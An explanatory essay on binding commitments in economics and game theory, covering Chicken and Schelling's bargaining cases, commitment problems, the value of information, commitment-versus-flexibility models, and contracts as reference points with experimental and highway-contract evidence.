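# Rigid and mistaken commitments: when binding agreements cannot adapt to new information

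## Binding commitments and three ways they go wrong

To make a commitment is to give up some later options or attach a penalty to them. People, firms and states commit themselves by signing contracts, staking their reputations or sending out agents with orders that nobody can change in time. They usually do so to influence what others will do, but they can be stuck with the commitment if it turns out badly. Both effects appear in the game of Chicken, an example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

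Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves they crash. The drivers are the players, and a payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Each cell of the table gives driver A's payoff first, then driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
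| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. If B is going to swerve, A does best to go straight, since 7 beats 6. If B is going straight, A does best to swerve, since 2 beats 0. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, justifies using equilibria as predictions because players could not all believe any other forecast, since at least one of them would then act differently from what it predicted. Chicken has one equilibrium in which A wins and one in which B wins. In a third, each driver goes straight at random one time in three, so they crash one time in nine. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium will occur.

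A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the crash to any other outcome is a Pareto improvement, but moving from A's victory to the double swerve is not, because A's payoff drops from 7 to 6. Even an equilibrium can leave room for a Pareto improvement. In a game that Myerson describes, two people who expect aggression from each other get 20 each. They would each get 50 if both were friendly, but a person who turns friendly alone gets nothing.

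In the version Collins tells in *Strategic moves and commitment*, A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it from the window while B watches. A can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. B now gets 2 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so B swerves, and A gets 7 despite having fewer options. If B throws out a wheel at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around this idea. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the final moment when one party could still prevent the collision. A party that commits itself leaves that chance to the other side and makes sure the other side knows it. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, neither has that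 chance. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first had the idea as a graduate student, then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Myerson credits him with turning game theorists towards questions of commitment, which their models in the 1950s had largely assumed away.

### Binding, credible, irrevocable, unconditional

Schelling's main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, the seller gives in. The $5,000 is the buyer's revocation cost, the amount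 an agent loses by backing down. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a formal model on the same idea, in which the revocation cost rises with the size of the concession.

Writers often confuse four properties of such a commitment. It is binding if its maker would lose more than they would gain by backing down. It is credible if the other party expects the maker to keep to it. It is irrevocable if the maker has no way to undo it. It is unconditional if its content stays the same whatever happens later and whatever the other party does.

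The bet on the house is binding but not irrevocable. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and warn that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so the offer is worth taking. Such a bet protects the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has some reason to refuse.

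The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is binding and irrevocable but not credible. The Soviet government builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, and plans to announce it a few days later. The attack comes before the announcement, and the machine could have deterred only people who knew about it. Schelling makes a similar point about the house buyer, whose device needlessly gives up flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it.

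A threat can also be credible without a binding commitment. A country that threatens to fight if invaded, or a shop that threatens to match a competitor's price cut, may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling limits the problem of commitment to threats that the person making them would prefer not to carry out when the time comes.

He uses wage negotiations as an example of a demand that is unconditional but still revocable. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 tell their members that the company could pay $2, and that negotiators who come back with much less are incompetent. The demand for $2 then stands whatever management replies. The officials could still sign for $1.80, but they might lose their positions over it. A deterrent threat, however, has to be conditional. The commitment must be to punish the rival if it acts and to refrain if it doesn't, because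 a rival that will be punished either way has no reason to hold back.

All four properties can coincide. According to *Game Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cortez burned the ships on which his small force had landed in Mexico. His soldiers could no longer retreat, and because he did it in plain view, the Aztecs concluded that he had good reason for confidence and withdrew to the hills.

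Negotiators face a standing pressure towards the rigid end of this range. Schelling observes that any loophole the threatened party can see weakens the threat, and he advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out. But closing these loopholes removes the ways out that would be useful if the commitment proved wrong.

### How a commitment fails

Surplus is the total gain the parties would get from agreeing, compared with not agreeing. If a seller would accept anything above $15,000 for a house and a buyer values it at $20,000, the surplus is $5,000, and the price determines how they divide it. An impasse is a failure to agree when an agreement would have left every party better off. Myerson describes a game, similar to Chicken, in which the risk of fighting can eliminate the entire surplus. Two players can each claim or leave an asset worth 99, and if both claim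 it, each loses 1. If a shared custom determines who owns the asset, the owner claims it and the other player leaves it. Without such a custom, in the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each claims the asset 99 percent of the time, they clash about 98 percent of the time, and each gains zero on average.

Judgments about a commitment also depend on whether they are made ex ante, before the relevant information has arrived, or ex post, after it has. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this distinction to explain why war is puzzling. Each government may think ex ante that fighting is a gamble worth taking, but ex post both would have been better off reaching the same settlement without war, because fighting always causes losses.

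Finally, an incomplete contract is an agreement that does not cover some circumstances that could arise. Nearly every real contract is incomplete, because nobody can list every contingency and a longer list costs more to write.

A slightly extended version of one of Schelling's cases can illustrate different ways commitments go wrong. A company's directors authorise an agent to buy a house for at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows it.

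Suppose house prices rise while the directors are away. They knew prices could change, and the $16,000 limit was sensible when they set it. Now the house is worth $25,000 to the company and the seller will not take less than $18,000, but the agent has no authority to pay that much. Because the commitment did not allow for a foreseeable change, the company cannot make a purchase that would benefit it.

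Or suppose that prices don't change, but the seller's bank has always had the right to block any sale below $18,000, and no director ever imagined that a bank could have such a right. The directors' limit was mistaken from the start. Failing to imagine a possibility is different from misjudging its odds. If the directors had thought of a veto but considered it unlikely, they could have weighed the risk or told the agent what to do if the bank blocked the sale.

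In the last case, the directors have overlooked nothing about the house or the market. The parties bargain by letter, and an offer binds its signer immediately, before the other side receives it. The company signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller is signing one for $19,000. Either price would have given both sides a share of the $5,000, but because each is now bound to a different price, they reach an impasse. Schelling notes that letter-writers who understand their situation will allow for the chance that the other has already signed, so an impasse can occur even when both sides knowingly took the risk.

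After such a stalemate, both sides want the commitments undone, but they disagree about how, because each way of undoing them leads to a different price. Schelling thought they might be unable to cooperate in undoing them. Common remedies are conditions written in beforehand, renegotiation, exit for a fee, and time limits, but they do not suit every failure equally. For example, the directors could have tied their limit to an index of house prices, but an index would not have helped with the bank or with a letter already in the post.

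### The commitment problem

Much of the literature deals with the opposite problem, in which agents fail to cooperate because they cannot bind themselves. Fearon defines commitment problems as situations where the sides cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer because at least one would have an incentive to break it. In his simplest example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust it. Repeated dealings don't help either, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

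The lecture slides *Commitment Problems* work through a case with shifting power. A large group divides resources with a small group, which can accept its share or fight. The small group can also fight earlier, when it has a better chance of winning because the large group has not yet consolidated its position. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each side loses 10 by fighting, and the small group's chance of victory is 60 percent now and 30 percent later. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the small group and 40 − 10 = 30 to the large one. If the small group waits, fighting later would bring it only 30 − 10 = 20, so the large group will offer it only 20. The small group therefore attacks now. A promise of 60 units, if kept, would leave the large group with 40 and make each side 10 better off than fighting now. But once the small group has passed up its chance to fight early, the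 large group would gain by breaking the promise. Fearon explains preventive war between states in the same way, arguing that the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes. If you help me build my house in return for my promise to help with yours, I no longer need to keep the promise once mine is finished. Hobbes's solution was a government that punishes people who break their promises.

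The label "commitment problem" is easy to overuse. Powell (2006) warns that calling each of a set of cases a commitment problem explains nothing if an inability to commit is all they have in common, and he argues that the three varieties Fearon distinguishes are closely related. To tell a commitment problem from the house buyer's failures, it is enough to ask what more binding power would have done. It would have saved the gunslingers, but the two letter-writers already had too much of it.

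The two problems are easy to confuse because they look alike to the party that wants to get out. If the large group had been able to bind itself to hand over 60 units, it could later have complained, plausibly, that the balance of power had shifted and the terms were out of date. But that shift was the reason for the promise. A rule that released parties whenever circumstances had turned against them would have released the large group too, and the small group would have foreseen this and attacked.

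### Bad outcomes and mistaken commitments

Regret, even when well-founded, is therefore weak evidence that someone should not have committed. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. During a lawsuit this right looks like a pure liability, but it had earlier allowed the company to borrow and sign contracts, since nobody lends to a borrower that no court can force to repay.

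Threats are also easy to misjudge, because a deterrent threat that works is never carried out. Observers see only failed threats carried out, at a moment when punishment hurts both sides and no longer deters anything. Judged by those cases alone, every such threat would look foolish.

Suppose a driver in Chicken thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other driver has already thrown away the wheel, and expects the other to swerve otherwise. Throwing away the wheel is then worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3 on average, while keeping it and swerving is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. On these payoffs, throwing away the wheel was the better choice given what the driver believed at the time, even if the cars then collide. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 0, throwing away the wheel is worth −3.7 on average, so it is a mistake even when the other driver swerves.

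This test is harder to apply to the directors who never thought of the bank. Given what they had considered, they chose well, since the $16,000 limit was the better choice in every case they had in mind. Their commitment counts as mistaken only from the standpoint of someone who had thought of the bank's veto but otherwise knew no more than they did.

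## What binding gains and what it costs

An agent who makes a commitment chooses an action before learning everything that bears on it. The cost of doing so has an exact form. Let s be the state of the world, a an action, and u(a, s) the payoff from that action in that state. An agent who waits can take the best action in each state, and on average gets E[max u(a, s)], where E means an average weighted by probability. An agent who acts first has to choose one action for all states, and the best of these yields max E[u(a, s)]. The cost of acting first is the difference:

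E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]

Statisticians call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer and describes how ecologists use it to decide which uncertainties to study first. An agent who commits early gives up the kind of information that ecologists do research to get before they act.

The loss from committing early is never negative, because an agent who waits can ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. It is zero if the same action is best in every state. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains that information is valuable because it reduces the chance of a wrong decision. It uses separate measures for learning only some of the unknowns and for learning from a limited sample. Waiting usually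 brings only such partial information, and the formula then overstates the loss from committing early.

Suppose the directors who send an agent to buy a house can set a limit of $16,000 or $18,000, and the seller, who knows the limit, either charges exactly that or refuses to sell. In an ordinary market, the house is worth $20,000 to the company and the seller will accept $16,000. In a boom, which has a one in five chance of happening, the house is worth $25,000 and the seller wants at least $18,000. Without a limit, the seller knows that the agent can always ask for more money, and holds out for $1,000 less than the house is worth to the company. The table gives the company's gain in dollars.

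| | Ordinary market (80%) | Boom (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit of $16,000** | 4,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
| **Limit of $18,000** | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| **Best limit, set after seeing the market** | 4,000 | 7,000 | 4,600 |
| **No limit** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Directors who must set the limit in advance choose $16,000, and they lose 4,600 − 3,200 = $1,400 by not seeing the market first. But having a limit changes how the seller behaves, which is worth 4,600 − 1,000 = $3,600. The company therefore gains 3,600 − 1,400 = $2,200 by binding itself, compared with having no limit.

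Binding can easily lose an agent more than it gains. Suppose an agent gains 3 by binding itself because a rival backs off, but loses 10 in a bad state because it can't change course. If the bad state has probability p, binding is worth 3 − 10p on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 0.3. This counts the gain in both states, which is right if the rival backs off before anyone knows the state. If the rival backs off only in the good state, binding is worth 3(1 − p) − 10p, and p has to be below 3/13, or about 0.23. In either case, p has to include every bad state. Directors who had never imagined that a bank could block the sale would have set p too low.

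### Leaving some options open

An agent can also bind itself partially, by removing some options and keeping others. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) works out which options people should keep when they want to guard against their own later choices. Its main example is saving for retirement.

A person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and spending later, k. How much the person needs the money now depends on a "taste shock" θ, such as an illness or a broken boiler. Before the shock arrives, the person (the planner) wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the benefit of spending now and later. After it arrives, the same person (now the spender) wants to maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1. The planner and the spender agree about how much θ matters, but the spender cares less about the future, which is called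 present bias.

The planner moves first and can rule out any of the possible divisions of the money. The spender then learns θ and picks from what remains. The planner would leave only one option if there were no shocks, since the spender would learn nothing useful, and would leave every option open if there were no present bias.

As an intermediate case, suppose the person has 100 to spend, U and W are both logarithmic, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The planner wants to spend 100θ/(θ + 1) now, and the spender wants to spend 100θ/(θ + 0.8). At θ = 1, the planner would spend 50 and the spender 55.6.

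Ideally, the planner would let spending depend on the shock, allowing 50 if θ is 1 and 55.6 if θ is 1.25. Amador and colleagues point out that an ordinary contract could do this if an outsider could observe and verify the shock. But only the spender knows it, and a spender with θ = 1 would report 1.25 to receive 55.6, exactly the amount they wanted. The ideal plan can still work if there are only two possible shocks and the present bias is mild, because the larger sum is then too large to be tempting. With a continuous range of shocks, it fails because the spender can always ask for a slightly larger sum.

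In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared study a case where an audit can establish the facts at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the informed party choose freely up to a threshold. When the threshold is too restrictive, that party can request an audit and be allowed to take the action the facts justify.

### Why a minimum comes first

Without audits, the best set of options always includes a minimum level of saving, as long as the shock has an upper limit. In the example, the greatest possible need is θ = 1.5, and even then the planner would spend only 60. Any spender with θ above 1.2 wants to spend more than 60, which is more than the planner would choose under any shock. Letting these spenders choose different amounts would mean giving more to those with greater needs, when they are already spending too much. The planner gains nothing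 from that flexibility, so it removes the highest options and all of these spenders take the same amount.

The best cut-off is lower still, at θ = 1 in this example. Everyone with a greater need spends 55.6 and saves the minimum of 44.4. The planner would choose that split for someone with θ = 1.25, which is the average among the spenders who hit the minimum. The minimum is too strict for someone with θ = 1.5 and too lax for someone with θ = 1.1. Spenders with θ below 1 choose freely, and they all spend a little more than the planner would like. When present bias is stronger, the best minimum is higher and fewer people are free to choose.

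If the shock to the spender's needs has no upper limit, the planner may not want to rule out any level of spending. Amador and colleagues give an example with a Pareto distribution, a standard way of modelling rare but extreme events. In their example, the planner should not restrict the spender at all if extreme needs are common enough.

When needs are bounded, the optimal rule always includes a minimum level of savings. A minimum alone is optimal if and only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) rises with θ all the way up to the cut-off. Here F(θ) is the probability that the shock is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is its density, meaning how common shocks close to θ are. The condition holds whenever greater needs are at least as common as smaller ones. It also holds when greater needs are less common, as long as the density does not fall too steeply. With β = 0.8, the density can fall by about 6 percent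 for each 1 percent increase in θ. The condition becomes easier to meet as the present bias gets weaker.

If the density falls more steeply than that, the planner does better by also removing a range of options in the middle. Spenders who would have chosen from that range must then move either to its lower end, where they save more, as the planner wants, or to its upper end, where they save less. Because the density falls steeply, more of them are near the lower end and move down.

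*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a simple example of such a gap. An organisation sets limits for a manager who always wants to spend 0.1 more than the organisation would like. The manager's preferred amount is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. If the organisation allows only 0.4 and 0.9, the manager picks 0.4 when the preferred amount is 0.5, because 0.9 is too far from it, and picks 0.9 when the preferred amount is 1. Both choices are exactly what the organisation wants. The best simple cap, 0.9, also works perfectly when the manager prefers 1, but it lets the manager spend 0.5 when the organisation wants 0.4.

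But this design depends on knowing the probabilities, which are often unknown when people write rules. Jia therefore considers an organisation that knows only the average of the manager's preferred amounts and wants the rule that does best under the worst distribution with that average. If that average is larger than the manager's bias, the best rule is to draw a cap at random and announce it before the manager chooses. This beats any fixed cap, since each fixed cap does especially badly against some distribution. Jia acknowledges that legal caps are rarely set by lottery. Still, the result gives some support to simple caps, because every cap the lottery could produce is an ordinary one.

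### From a later self to another party

In the savings model, an agent restrains its later self and nobody else is involved. The entire benefit of binding therefore comes from changing the agent's own later behaviour, whereas in Chicken or the house sale it comes from changing what an opponent does.

Some of the conclusions do apply to relationships between different agents. Amador and colleagues use the same mathematics for citizens who write a constitution for a government that values public spending more than they do, and for parents who want a child to spend more time at school. In each case, one party sets the options, and a better-informed party who wants something different chooses among them.

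*The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) extends the approach to trade agreements. Two governments want an agreement that maximises their expected joint welfare. After they sign, the importing government learns how much political pressure its own industries will exert, and chooses a tariff without having to reveal this. Under certain conditions, the best agreement sets a maximum tariff and lets the importer charge less. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements have this form, and most members charge less than their maximum on at least some goods.

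The analogy is weaker for tariff caps because the savings model rules out payments that depend on the shock. That restriction is natural for a single person, but two governments could in principle pay each other. Amador and Bagwell find that governments with an efficient enough way to do this can improve on a simple cap. WTO rules do not require such payments, and governments rarely use them to settle disputes there.

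The model also doesn't help much in deciding how firm a bargaining demand should be. A government under little pressure may choose a tariff well below its cap, so its freedom to go lower is useful. But a house seller who knows that the buyer can pay up to $16,000 will insist on $16,000, so the buyer's freedom to pay less is of no use to him.

### When needs persist

Fiscal rules, which limit a government's spending, deficits or debt, have to last for many years. Halac and Yared (2014) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* that 7 countries had them in 1990 and 80 did by 2009. They model a government that is tempted to overspend each year and privately learns whether its need for spending is high or low. They compare the best permanent rule it could adopt at the start with the rule it would get by choosing again each year, before learning that year's need.

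If each year's need is independent of the last, the two rules are the same. A government that adopted the best rule at the start would have no reason to change it later, so the freedom to change it would do no harm. But needs tend to persist, since a recession or a war can last several years. Halac and Yared show that the two rules then differ, because a government choosing its rule at the start can set next year's limits to discourage overspending this year.

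It does this by making next year's limits too loose if the government spends a lot this year. A government that falsely claims a high need will probably have a low need next year too, and loose limits would lead to a lot of wasteful spending. The government is biased towards spending today, but it doesn't want its successors to overspend, so the prospect of loose limits deters it from lying. A government whose need really is high loses much less, because it will probably have a good use for the money next year as well. If needs were independent from year to year, looser limits would hurt both governments equally and deter neither.

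By the next year, though, the loose limits have already had their deterrent effect, and any government would prefer to tighten them before learning its new need. If it can, everyone will expect it to, and the limits will no longer deter. Under the rule chosen at the start, discipline weakens after each year of high need and returns after a year of low need. After enough years of high need in a row, the government can end up with the maximum possible debt, even under the best rule that could have been chosen at the start.

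Agreements between two parties also differ from self-control because their future terms can reward one party at the other's expense. In a contract between an employer and a worker, this can encourage honesty even if the shocks are independent. A government restraining itself cannot use such terms because there is no other party to reward or charge.

### When information hurts

The formula for the cost of binding relies on the rule that a single agent can never lose, on average, from learning more before choosing. This rule can fail when there are several agents. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) show this in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players in separate rooms each press one of two buttons, "cooperate" or "defect". Each cell gives player A's payoff first.

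| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, earning 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect, and their payoffs add up to 2. If someone removes the labels from the buttons, the players can only press at random, which makes the four outcomes equally likely, and the average total is (6 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 4.5. Knowing which button is which therefore lowers their combined payoff by 2.5 on average.

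Sandholm and Lesser use this example to explain why flexible contracts are not obviously better than rigid ones. A contract the parties can leave lets them act on new information, which could only help a single decision-maker. With two parties, each also has to deal with what the other will do with the information, so comparing the contracts requires working out how both parties would behave under each contract.

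Information can also hurt only the player who receives it. In Chicken, suppose driver A can see whether B has thrown away the steering wheel, and B knows this. B throws it away, A swerves, and A gets 2. If A wears a blindfold and B knows it, B can no longer influence A by throwing away the wheel. In the equilibrium where each driver goes straight one time in three, A gets about 4.7 on average. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of almost every pattern, including information that helps only the player who does not receive it. The exception is zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and it holds only if the players share the same beliefs.

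Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to the usual practice of comparing an equilibrium of a game in which a player is informed with an equilibrium of a different game in which the player is not. Neyman argues that both situations should be parts of one larger game, and proves that a player then cannot be worse off in equilibrium from becoming better informed if no one else's information changes. In Chicken, for example, if B cannot tell whether A is wearing the blindfold, taking it off does not change what B does, and A can only benefit from seeing the road. A was worse off in the original comparison because B knew A could see.

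Neyman's result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma with unlabelled buttons, because both players' information changes in that game. If neither player can read the labels, each gets 2.25 on average. If only one can, that player defects and averages 3, while the other averages 0.5. The other player could raise that 0.5 to 1 by reading the labels too. Each player therefore gains by reading the labels, whatever the other does, but if both read them, each gets 1 instead of 2.25. Both would be better off with a binding agreement to keep the labels covered.

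## Contracts with fixed terms when conditions change

Suppose a caterer and a client agree on a price six months before a wedding. The price is sensible when they sign, but by the week of the wedding, food may have become so expensive that the price no longer covers the caterer's costs. Economists who study incomplete contracts usually assume that the parties will then agree on new terms that leave both better off. But if people could always do this, they would often have no reason to fix a price so early, because they could wait until the last week and bargain then.

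In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) use the example of a wedding to explain why people fix prices early even though conditions may change. They argue that leaving the price open leads to resentment, and that resentful people do worse work.

### What a fixed price prevents

Before signing a contract, a client can choose among many caterers and a caterer among many weddings. A week before the wedding, neither can easily find a replacement, and each depends on the other for things no court can enforce. A judge can establish whether the caterer served food, but not how good the cake was or whether the client was friendly to the staff. Hart and Moore assume that this extra cooperation takes almost no effort, so people provide it if they feel well treated and hold some of it back if they don't. They call holding back while keeping to the letter of the contract "shading". A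 caterer can shade by using cheaper ingredients, and a client by paying late or giving a bad reference.

In their theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, and shades in proportion to how far the actual outcome falls short of it. Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be the damage a party does for each dollar of shortfall. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and the two have not agreed on a price. The buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller to receive 100. If they settle on a price p, the buyer falls short by p and the seller by 100 − p, so the total damage is θp + θ(100 − p) = 100θ.

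The damage is the same at every price, because paying the seller more only moves the resentment to the buyer. A promise not to shade doesn't help, since no court could enforce it. But if the parties fix a price while there is still competition, neither can complain later, because the seller knows no other seller was getting more and the buyer knows nobody was offering to supply for less.

### When the price no longer covers the cost

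Suppose the good is still worth 100 to the buyer, but costs the seller 20 with probability 0.8 and 80 with probability 0.2. Both parties will see the cost, but a court could not verify it, so they can't write a price that depends on it. Either can refuse to trade without penalty. If they fix a price of 50, the seller refuses when the cost is 80, and they lose a surplus of 20. Since this happens one time in five, the expected loss is 4.

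The buyer and seller could instead agree on a range of prices and let the buyer choose once the cost is known. With a range of 50 to 80, they always trade. When the cost is 80, the seller will accept only one price in the range, so there is nothing to dispute. When the cost is 20, the buyer chooses to pay 50. The seller had hoped for 80, so shading destroys 30θ of surplus. The table shows the remaining surplus.

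| | Cost of 20 (80%) | Cost of 80 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed price of 50** | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| **Range of 50 to 80** | 80 − 30θ | 20 | 68 − 24θ |
| **Range of 50 to 100** | 80 − 50θ | 20 − 20θ | 68 − 44θ |

The fixed price is better only if flexibility would cause shading losses of more than 4. This happens if θ is above 1/6 with the narrower range, or above 1/11 with the wider one. The threshold is lower for the wider range because the extra flexibility gives the parties more to quarrel about without making any more trades possible.

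A fixed price between 80 and 100 would avoid both problems, since it covers the seller's cost in either case. Hart and Moore show that such a price always exists when only the cost is uncertain. But a price of 80 leaves the buyer with a gain of 20, compared with an average of 40 at a price of 50. The buyer would agree to it only if the seller paid them upfront, and in this example the seller can't. When value and cost both vary, there may be no suitable price. If a good is worth 9 and costs nothing in one case, and is worth 20 and costs 10 in another, no price is both below 9 and above 10.

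Hart and Moore also use the theory to work out which terms to fix. They imagine a host who hires a musician for a party and will want either Bach or Shostakovich, depending on who comes. Suppose the right composer is worth 30 more to the host than the wrong one, and costs the musician 4 more to play. If the host and musician fix the composer in advance, they will be wrong half the time, at an average cost of (30 − 4)/2 = 13. If the host chooses on the night, the musician is disappointed by 4 and shading costs 4θ, which is at most 4. They should therefore leave the music open. They should still fix the fee, because changing it only moves money from one to the other. Hart and Moore see ordinary employment the same way, as a fixed wage combined with the employer's right to choose the task.

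A fixed price can stop preventing quarrels if the market moves far enough. An employee who accepted a fair wage may resent it when the employer later pays a less skilled newcomer more. In the example with a fixed price of 50, if every comparable seller now gets at least 70, the seller feels entitled to 70, and shading costs 20θ even though the contract allows only one price. Hart and Moore therefore suggest that it may be sensible to fix the price of a wedding six months away, but better to leave it open for one five years away.

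They describe their assumptions about resentment as strong and partly ad hoc. The trade-off disappears if, for example, buyers neither resent a high price nor shade. The parties could then let the seller name the price, and the seller would have nothing to resent.

### A laboratory test

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory with students in Zurich, who traded for money in groups of two buyers and two sellers. Each seller could supply both buyers, so the sellers had to compete. As in the example above, the good cost 20 to produce with probability 0.8 and 80 otherwise. It was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Providing low quality cost the seller 5 more, so no seller could profit from it. Anyone who didn't trade received 10.

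Buyers first chose between a rigid contract, with a single price, and a flexible one, with a range of prices up to 140. An auction then set the rigid price or the bottom of the flexible range. Either one started at 35 and rose until a seller accepted. Next, everyone learned the cost. A rigid contract led to trade only if the cost was low, because the rules kept its price at 75 or less. Under a flexible contract, the buyer chose a price from the range, and that price had to be at least 95 if the cost was high. Finally, the seller chose the quality.

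Sellers shaded far more under flexible contracts than under rigid ones, and buyers chose rigid contracts half the time. If the students had cared only about money, no seller would have shaded and every buyer would have chosen the flexible contract.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Average price when cost was low** | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| **Shading when cost was low** | 6% | 25% |
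| **Shading when cost was high** | no trade | 30% |
| **Average buyer profit** | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| **Average seller profit** | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers earned more from rigid contracts in all five sessions. They would have done so even if they had always chosen the most profitable price under the flexible contract, which would have earned them 73.2 on average. But buyers and sellers together earned almost the same under the two contracts, 96.0 and 96.1, because the trades that rigid contracts blocked reduced earnings about as much as the additional shading under flexible ones. The buyers' gain therefore came at the sellers' expense, and the experiment provides no evidence that rigidity made the pair better off.

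The pattern of shading is hard to explain by a simple dislike of unequal outcomes. Sellers earned less under rigid contracts, so sellers who punish unequal outcomes should have shaded more under those contracts. The difference also can't be due to different kinds of sellers taking different contracts, because every seller traded under both types. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded, 24 shaded only under flexible contracts, and 17 shaded at least once under a rigid one.

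In one of two further variations, Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the flexible range from 140 to 95, just enough to allow trade when costs were high. Shading at high cost fell from 30 to 5 percent. Buyers' average profits, weighted by the odds of each cost, rose to about 77 from flexible contracts, compared with about 79 from rigid ones. As the theory predicts, a little flexibility reduced buyers' profits much less than a lot of flexibility did.

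In the other variation, prices were drawn at random from the earlier auctions instead of being set by a new one. Shading under rigid contracts rose from 6 to 16 percent, and buyers no longer earned significantly more from them. In a related experiment the same three economists published in 2009, the buyer knew the price before choosing the type of contract, and 33 percent of sellers shaded under rigid contracts. Sellers seem to accept a low fixed price more readily when competition produced it than when it looks like the buyer's decision. A rigid contract dictated by a powerful party may therefore cause the resentment that a fixed price is supposed to prevent.

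The experiment establishes that a contract's form can change how people behave at a given price. It can't establish which form is better in general, because the answer depends on numbers that the experimenters chose. Fehr and colleagues point out that a higher chance of the bad state, or less damaging shading, could reverse the ranking of the contracts. The students also traded anonymously with new partners each round, and could neither make informal promises nor renegotiate. The same economists added both possibilities to a later experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*

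### The cost of changing a highway contract

Outside the laboratory, parties often change a contract that no longer fits. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project involved about 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts, which added $1.6 billion to its cost. Much of that money paid for necessary work that would have cost money even with better plans, so the cost of a poor fit has to be separated from the cost of the work.

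*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates adaptation costs in highway paving contracts, meaning everything a change costs beyond the work itself, such as idle crews, rescheduled deliveries, haggling and lawsuits. It puts them at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, or $75,000 to $140,000 on a $1 million contract.

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a 2007 draft by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, explains how California's transportation department awards contracts. The department lists the materials a job needs and estimates the quantities. Contractors bid a price for each unit, and the lowest total wins. In one illustration, a contractor bids $25 per ton for 25,000 tons of asphalt, $9 per square yard for 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, and $5 each for 50 rumble strips, for a total of $715,250. The unit prices are fixed, but the actual quantities nearly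 always differ from the estimates. The engineers may also discover that the ground is unstable and that the job needs work nobody had listed.

The economists could not observe adaptation costs directly, so they inferred them from the bids. An experienced contractor who expects to earn an extra dollar of profit from later changes should bid a dollar less to win the job. In the draft, however, bids rose by about two dollars for each dollar contractors could expect to receive for certain kinds of change. Contractors evidently expected these changes to cost more than they would bring in, and passed the difference on to the state.

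One weakness of this method is that difficult projects may attract both higher bids and more changes, even if the changes are cheap. The economists controlled for detailed cost estimates and for each firm's distance from the site. State engineers also have some discretion over payments for changes, so the economists used differences between engineers to isolate variation in these payments that was unrelated to the difficulty of the job. The estimates remained large, but they still depend on contractors predicting changes well. They also combine the effects of resentment and haggling with those of disruption, so they don't measure shading alone.

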